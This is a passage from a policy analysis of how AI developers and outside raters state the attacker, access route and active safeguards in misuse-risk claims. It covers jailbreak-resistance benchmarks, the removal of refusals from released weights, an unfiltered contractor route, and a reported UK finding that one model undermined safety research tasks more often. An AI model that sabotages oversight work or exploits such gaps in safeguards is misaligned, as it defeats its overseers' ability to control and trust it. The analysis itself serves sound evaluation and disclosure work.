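The Future of Life Institute also makes statements about misuse protection, and these need the same three conditions. The current harms domain of its index uses scores from several outside benchmarks. One, from the Center for AI Safety, uses virology questions that experts think a model should refuse.

| Model | Score on hazardous virology questions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3 |
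| Grok 4.3 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large | 100 |

The score must be the share of questions that the model did not refuse, because it goes directly into an average in which lower is better. The index instead defines the score as a refusal rate, which would make DeepSeek and Mistral perfect.

GPT-5.5's score of 84 applies mainly to users who already know enough to ask the test's expert-level questions. The sheet doesn't show whether OpenAI's content filters were on, which readers need to know to judge how easily a customer could misuse the model. If the filters were on, the score suggests a serious weakness in the product. If they were off, it measures only the model's trained refusals, and a customer might have found most of the same questions blocked.

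Another benchmark, AIR-Bench, measures how often models refuse requests that break government rules or company policies. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 0.94 out of 1, the highest among the eight companies with scores and just ahead of OpenAI. A few pages later, the institute notes that Z.ai releases its leading model's weights without protection against tampering. That score therefore applies only to the unmodified model, not to copies whose refusals someone has removed.

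According to the indicator on fine-tuning, malicious actors may use a full release of the weights to remove safety mechanisms. The indicator describes this route but not how skilled the actors would have to be.

The grading scale also causes confusion because an F in Risk Assessment means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled", which combines a statement about a company's documents with one about actual harm. Alibaba Cloud got an F because reviewers found little or nothing to assess. Yet its model had the highest average, 0.98, on a Stanford benchmark that includes jailbreaks and harmful requests. Neither the grade nor the score shows whether the model is safe against a determined attacker.

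The institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful, because it can't check individual claims. It doesn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their weights, since they rarely disclose this. It therefore can't judge the risk of theft, and much of the developers' case for their strongest closed models depends on that risk.

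### SaferAI's scores for promises

SaferAI rates what companies promise to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54%.

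The researchers deliberately left out system cards. They argue that a policy is a standing commitment, while a card may describe a test that the company never repeats. Cards also vary so much, even between models from one company, that they are difficult to compare fairly. An earlier version of the ratings, from 2024, covered all public documents. Leaving out cards makes the scores more consistent, but it means readers can't use them to tell whether any published claim states its conditions.

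One criterion covers the attacker, one access route and the safeguards together. It requires a company to justify that its testers' elicitation matches what potential attackers could do with their resources and methods. As an example, SaferAI suggests testing a fine-tuned or helpful-only model in case attackers obtain the weights. OpenAI scored 90% on this criterion, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies zero.

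The weights multiply down to only 1.5% of the total score, however:

0.25 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.015

A company could therefore go from zero to full marks on this criterion and gain 1.5 percentage points overall.

Describing the attacker also isn't enough to earn points on this criterion. Magic described a cyber attacker unusually clearly but got one of the five zeros because it didn't explain how its testing would match such a person's efforts.

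A second relevant criterion, worth 4% of the total, is whether companies publish models of how harm could occur. According to SaferAI's glossary, a threat scenario should specify the type of actor, including whether it is a state and how skilled it is. The criterion's checklist doesn't repeat this requirement, so a company could earn credit for a scenario that describes the attacker only vaguely. Meta and xAI scored highest, with 50% each.

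The researchers acknowledge that companies don't always do what they promise, noting that xAI released Grok 4 without a card after committing to share its evaluation results. They also acknowledge that they score whether a commitment exists, so a company could set a threshold far too high and still do well. Scoring involves judgement, although they publish a quotation and reasons for each of the 780 scores. SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, which came third with 24%. That is an awkward position for a rater, though readers can check the score against the published reasons.

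These ratings and the AI Safety Index are only partly independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for the Index's safety frameworks domain and received the underlying evidence from SaferAI, though its own panel decided the grades. If both rate a company's policy poorly, that is weaker confirmation than two independent reviews would be.

### Stanford's index and Stein-Perlman's two sites

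Stanford published its transparency index in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The latest edition's questions about safeguards concern the product as a whole, not a particular test.

For the December 2025 edition of the index, according to Stanford CRFM, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted transparency reports on their own flagship models. The index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. A company can therefore earn credit for facts that its system card lacks. The edition also covers models that are now old, such as o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

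Zach Stein-Perlman's two websites were closer in purpose to a check on individual claims. AI Lab Watch scored companies on their work to avert catastrophic risks, and AISafetyClaims.org tracked what companies said about the safety of their models. When he objected that Anthropic had excluded many employees from its security claim, he named both an attacker and a route, so his objection passes the test for watchdogs.

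Comparing AI Lab Watch with SaferAI also shows how much a ranking depends on what the rater counts. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. SaferAI attributes the difference to its narrower focus on policies, where Meta makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release.

SaferAI cites AI Lab Watch's finding that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft safety policy, and that xAI had removed those thresholds by the time it published the final version. Neither a letter grade nor a policy score would reveal this. A rater can notice it only by comparing the test results with the company's earlier draft.

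Both sites are now out of date. The Future of Life Institute says AISafetyClaims.org was last updated on 1 September 2025 and AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025. Both dates are before any of the Mythos models or GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research, but its staff now add the newer papers.

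## What have outside reviewers found missing, and which omissions are defensible?

Outside reviewers have found that developers often don't make clear which safeguards were on during a test. Reviewers have written much less about whether developers specify the attacker and the access route. Most of their criticism is about unexplained conclusions, unclear baselines and weak test methods, which doesn't show whether developers stated these three conditions. Developers have good reasons to withhold attack plans and working jailbreaks, but those reasons seldom justify omitting the conditions, because a developer can state each one in a sentence that wouldn't help an attacker.

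### Missing information about safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, made the most direct criticism of this kind. In March 2025 they reported that companies rarely tested a model both with its safeguards and without them. They want both results because each combination supports a different decision:

| | With safeguards, the model reliably refuses | With safeguards, the model often complies |
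|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, no dangerous ability | Probably safe through an API or as open weights | May be safe now, but a stronger model would need better safeguards |
| Without safeguards, dangerous ability | May be safe through a restricted API, but not as open weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

A reader who knows only that a model refuses harmful requests can't tell whether publishing its weights would be safe. The safeguards condition therefore affects what a claim implies about access.

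Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place, so the results don't cover a version from which a customer had removed them. Customers of Google's Vertex AI service could fine-tune the model without restrictions on the training data, which Bowen and colleagues thought made the safeguards trivial to remove.

Meta wrote that it had found no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1, but didn't make clear whether the tested model could refuse. In a separate cyber study, it described models as running "without guardrails" although they still refused some requests. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of Claude without explaining how often it refused. Bowen and colleagues add that Anthropic reported no results with safeguards on. That criticism is too harsh for Claude 3, since Anthropic described a biology trial run with and without safeguards. They praised OpenAI's o1 card, which had detailed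 figures for the model with and without safeguards.

Some of this has improved. Meta reported Muse Spark's risk with and without mitigations, and by 2026 SecureBio was testing some OpenAI models with filters off or refusals removed.

In a newer complaint, the Norwegian research institute Simula objected that Anthropic had added a measure that lowers performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Simula had compared the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic did disclose the safeguard in the first version of the card, where it described limits on requests for help with developing frontier language models and wrote that these limits would "not be visible to the user".

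The hidden limits were aimed at rival AI developers, not weapon-makers, so they have little direct bearing on misuse-risk claims. But an outside tester who hadn't read the card could have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the model's best. Anthropic later replaced the limits with a switch to an older Opus model and revised the card to match.

Visible switches complicate testing too. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how outside testers handled them on ordinary benchmarks. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, a separate log recorded when Claude Opus 4.8 had answered in Fable 5's place. Through the API, the same trigger produced a refusal, which the tester could either count as a failure or resolve by sending the question to Opus 4.8. Testers tried to measure either Fable 5 alone or the product as customers get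 it. A score for "Fable 5" could therefore describe one model or a mixture of two, so testers have to report which they measured.

### An access route without filters

Stein-Perlman complained in August 2025 that it was unclear whether some companies' protections were always on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has since disclosed a gap in its own protections. Between May 2025 and April 2026, its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

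This omission concerns both the access route and the safeguards. In its May 2025 report on the Opus 4 protections, Anthropic set out which users the filters would apply to and who could be exempt. Its deployment standard covered "generally accessible systems", and a contractor platform arguably isn't one, so the original claim may have been correct as worded. But a reader would reasonably have assumed that the filters applied to everyone without an exemption.

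The claim's *stated* marks don't change, because they only cover what was reported. The figures count all kinds of conversations, so they don't show that anyone sought help with a weapon.

Reviewers had almost no way to find this gap from published documents, but they have also rarely asked about access. Neither Stein-Perlman's June 2025 post on test results nor Epoch AI's review of biological tests from the same month addresses how the assumed attacker would get access to the model.

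### The assumed attacker and the people tested

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, reviewed eight developers' tests for biological risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a similar attacker, with few resources and a moderate scientific background. They doubted that the tests showed much about such an attacker.

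Ho and Berg discuss two objections from sceptics of the risk. Some sceptics argue that laboratory work needs physical skill, which people learn by practice and a written test can't measure. Another objection is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg accept that existing tests barely address either objection. They reply that virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles, and that quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory.

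The laboratory objection depends on whether the threat actor already has access to a laboratory, which developers could state. A claim about someone who has to build a laboratory from nothing is much weaker than one about someone who already works in one. The term "novice" doesn't distinguish between them, because a technician with laboratory access may know little virology.

A mid-2026 review of uplift research found 11 trials that compared people with and without a language model. The two laboratory trials used novices, and researchers had tested experts only on written tasks such as planning. But people with some training can ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes, and the reviewer argued that they would probably be the first group a model could help to a dangerous level.

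The literature search wasn't systematic, so it may have missed trials, and experts are costly to recruit for weeks of laboratory work. The gap in expert trials still matters in practice, because the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that Anthropic's latest threat report includes cases of misuse by scientific researchers.

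This criticism is about which attackers the evidence covers. A developer can describe its attacker clearly without having tested anyone similar, but the gap in testing makes the description more important. If a developer writes only that a model gives "no significant uplift", readers may assume the claim includes experienced biologists, whom the laboratory trials left out.

### Criticisms about something else

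In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers usually don't explain why strong test results still indicate safety. OpenAI reported four biological tests for o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI called the test close to saturation, and it matched or beat the human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed o3 below its High threshold, without explaining what result would have put it above.

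He made similar complaints about Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon, and supported this with six multiple-choice tests and no human comparison. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its threshold but mostly did not explain which tests mattered for the decision. For cyber attacks, OpenAI relied partly on its models not solving enough professional-level hacking challenges, yet its Deep Research system solved 70% of them.

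These gaps are in the reasoning that connects a test to a conclusion, so they aren't evidence about whether a claim states the three conditions. Reviewers found such a gap in the o3 claim even though OpenAI had stated both the attacker and the safeguards.

No company answered in the discussion under the post. One commenter partly defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning and so reveal little about practical usefulness. That is a fair reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but, as the commenter also noted, it doesn't explain how Anthropic decided that one model might be dangerous and the other wasn't. Reed and colleagues offer a better defence, that developers may reasonably weigh many kinds of evidence together instead of setting a fixed pass mark. They still want developers to publish an indicative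 set of results that would change their own conclusions.

Ho and Berg examined one of Anthropic's thresholds in detail. In a trial on acquiring biological weapons, Anthropic treated a "total uplift" of five times the internet-only group's score as a sign of significant additional risk. That group scored 25%, so the group with the model would have needed:

5 × 25% = 125%

This is impossible if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic didn't give the range of possible scores, nor did it publish the grading rubric. It also gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which Ho and Berg guess might be the difference between the groups divided by the score with the model. If *c* is the internet-only score and *u* the score with the model, a fivefold uplift then gives:

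(*u* − *c*) / *u* = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8

On this reading, the two figures express the same requirement, so the second doesn't resolve the problem. With a baseline of 25% and a maximum of 100%, total uplift could be at most fourfold and raw uplift at most 0.75. Results could reach the threshold only if the internet-only group scored 20% or less, or if the scale went above 100%. Stein-Perlman called the trial's thresholds absurd. A less severe explanation is that Anthropic used an unusual scale, but readers can't confirm this without one more number.

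The missing number concerns the baseline and scoring, so it doesn't count against the card on threat actor, access or safeguard conditions. In the same card, Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and said it had funded longer studies of laboratory skills.

Despite these complaints, Ho and Berg considered Anthropic largely justified in turning on its stronger protections for Opus 4. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but the tests were too limited to rule it out, and models were doing very well on them. A high score on an easy test is ambiguous, although a low score would be good evidence of safety. Poor evidence can therefore justify extra protection for Opus 4, but it doesn't justify confidence that Sonnet 4 was safe, so Stein-Perlman's criticism has more force for Sonnet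 4.

Reviewers also often complained about elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic got 0.21 from the model informally known as Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had got 0.51. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable, and Stein-Perlman allowed that the company might have a good reason for the difference. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods and raised the result on one set from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind corrected one of its own scores on an AI research test from about 0.15 to 0.72 after allowing several attempts instead of one.

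Elicitation failures, such as missing tools, formatting errors and too few attempts, make a model look less capable than it is. Refusals during testing can have the same effect, so the two are easy to confuse, but refusals belong to the safeguards condition. Elicitation failures can spoil a test even when the developer has described the safeguards exactly.

Simula's main finding, which also falls outside the conditions, is that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because those results depend on internal testing systems, large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. Simula found similar limits in the OpenAI and Google cards, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either about comparisons with other models and about contamination (test questions that had leaked into the training data). But it criticised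 Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contamination. Disclosing more than competitors is a partial defence of Anthropic, but it doesn't help readers check the results.

Simula also thought Anthropic had presented some declines in safety under a reassuring headline. In one case, the UK government found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. That finding concerns the model's own conduct rather than misuse by a person. The card included it, so the complaint is about emphasis.

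### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The strongest reason to omit details is that some would help an attacker. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* set out what members of the industry body thought developers should publish about biological tests. It addresses information hazards, meaning details that could help someone cause harm, and attention hazards, meaning publicity that could give someone the idea.

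| Tier | Audience | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, type of test, participants' expertise, models tested, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | "Fully specified threat models", detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results |
| 3 | The developer and others directly responsible for the risk | Ways to exploit a specific model, training data, private test sets |

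A fully specified threat model could amount to an outline of an attack, including the agent, the hardest steps and how an AI model could help with them. It makes sense to leave these details out of a public report. For the most severe threats, the Forum recommends keeping most of them private even within trusted networks.

The word "fully" matters, though, because the Forum wants developers to publish the participants' expertise in biology and their experience with AI. It evidently doesn't think disclosing skill levels is dangerous in itself. It also puts general risk levels "both pre- and post-mitigation" in the public tier, which covers part of the safeguards condition. It doesn't assign the attacker's access route to any tier. A developer therefore can't cite these recommendations as a reason to omit all three conditions.

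The Forum allows exceptions that depend on the result. For example, it advises against naming a tested model if the results would reveal a vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. It also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims a model lacks an ability. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may keep most potentially harmful details private and publish only the overall risk level.

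That distinction is reasonable for hazardous details. But now that leading developers treat their best models as possibly dangerous, they have a better excuse for saying less, even though claims about these models depend more on safeguards and access than older claims did. Readers are least able to judge claims that give an overall risk level without its conditions.

Members of the Forum also disagreed about elicitation. Many experts wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model for testing, but there wasn't enough agreement to put this in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent or the general kinds of tools used. This would also suit attempts to break safeguards, because disclosing that testers spent six weeks on them wouldn't reveal which jailbreak succeeded.

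### Commercial secrecy and time pressure

Developers also withhold information to protect their business. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) notes that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company redact or summarise results to protect safety or intellectual property. Another developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also mentions information hazards and commercially sensitive information.

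Companies can easily defend keeping training data, private test questions and the software that gets the best performance from a model secret, but secrecy is a poor reason to omit the threat actor, access and safeguard conditions. Competitors gain almost nothing from learning that the assumed attacker has a biology degree, and the company already has to tell customers how they can get the product. Ho and Berg also doubt that the hazards of disclosure fully explain what the cards omit, because developers often leave out harmless facts such as the range of possible scores.

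Time pressure probably explains many omissions, though developers rarely cite it in their reports. McCaslin and colleagues describe several internal teams and outside testers working to tight commercial deadlines, which makes mistakes more likely. They suggest that a card should state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. A hurried team might reasonably postpone a new human trial, but it has less excuse for leaving out a description of the attacker when the company's safety policy already contains one.

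STREAM includes a fill-in template to save time. One sentence has blanks for the type of threat actor and the kind of threat. In another, the developer indicates whether the tested model had "the full deployment set" or "a reduced set" of safeguards. Like STREAM's criteria, the template has no place for the attacker's access route.

### STREAM's attestation rule

Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive details out of its card without losing points. It must publish a general description, give the details to an independent party such as a government AI institute, confirm in the card that it has shared them, and include a statement from that party about the withheld information. McCaslin and colleagues flag where they expect developers to need this rule, but developers can use it wherever they reasonably believe that publication would be against the public interest.

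For safeguards, a developer could publish that testers spent 240 hours trying to get past the filters and give the successful methods only to the institute. The institute could confirm that the methods were serious and that the developer had described the outcome fairly. Readers would still have to trust the institute, but it has better incentives than a company that wants to release its product.

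An attestation also lets readers tell whether a missing safeguards condition was withheld for security or left out by mistake. In Samadi's scoring scheme, a redaction can earn partial credit if the developer explains what it has withheld and why, while information that is missing without explanation earns little or none.

The closest examples concern risks other than misuse. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work, and published its assessment of both the argument and the redactions. In another review, METR examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report along the lines they had discussed. A reviewer with full access can therefore vouch for the withheld material and also influence what the developer publishes.

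According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a report only if the model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic itself judges the report to be "significantly redacted". In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, notes that the trust had not used this power for the August report and thinks it should do so next time.

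### Testing the three conditions in one sentence

The table gives an invented sentence for each condition, with the kind of detail that a developer could still withhold.

| Condition | Sentence for the public report | Detail to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | "The attackers are a few people with undergraduate science degrees and about $15,000." | The agent, the hardest steps and how the model helps with them |
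| Access route | "They use ordinary paid accounts and do not have the weights." | The location of an unfiltered route that is still open |
| Active safeguards | "We tested the model with its refusals removed and its filters off." | Working jailbreaks and the exact settings of the filters |

The sentence about the threat actor is safe to publish because attackers already know their own qualifications and budget. STREAM's sample text contains a similar description, and developers publish shorter ones in their thresholds. Anthropic went further in one of its periodic risk reports, with about two pages on its threat model for new chemical and biological weapons. Developers should be more careful when explaining why a particular group is dangerous, since describing what holds novices back could also show novices what to work on.

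The safeguards sentence describes a private test version that the attacker can't use. If the developer tests the public product instead, it can name the general types of protection, because anyone whose request gets blocked learns that a filter exists. A developer should fix a specific failure before disclosing it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that such information could become more widely available after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months.

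The access route is usually the easiest condition to state, because developers advertise how people can use their products. It can also be the hardest when one route has weaker protection than the others. If Anthropic had announced in 2025 that its contractor platforms had no biological filters, attackers would have learned that they could avoid the filters by getting contractor work. Anthropic could instead have written that its claim covered public products and "not every restricted system". That would have hinted at a gap without revealing where it was, and readers would have known not to apply the claim to everyone with access.
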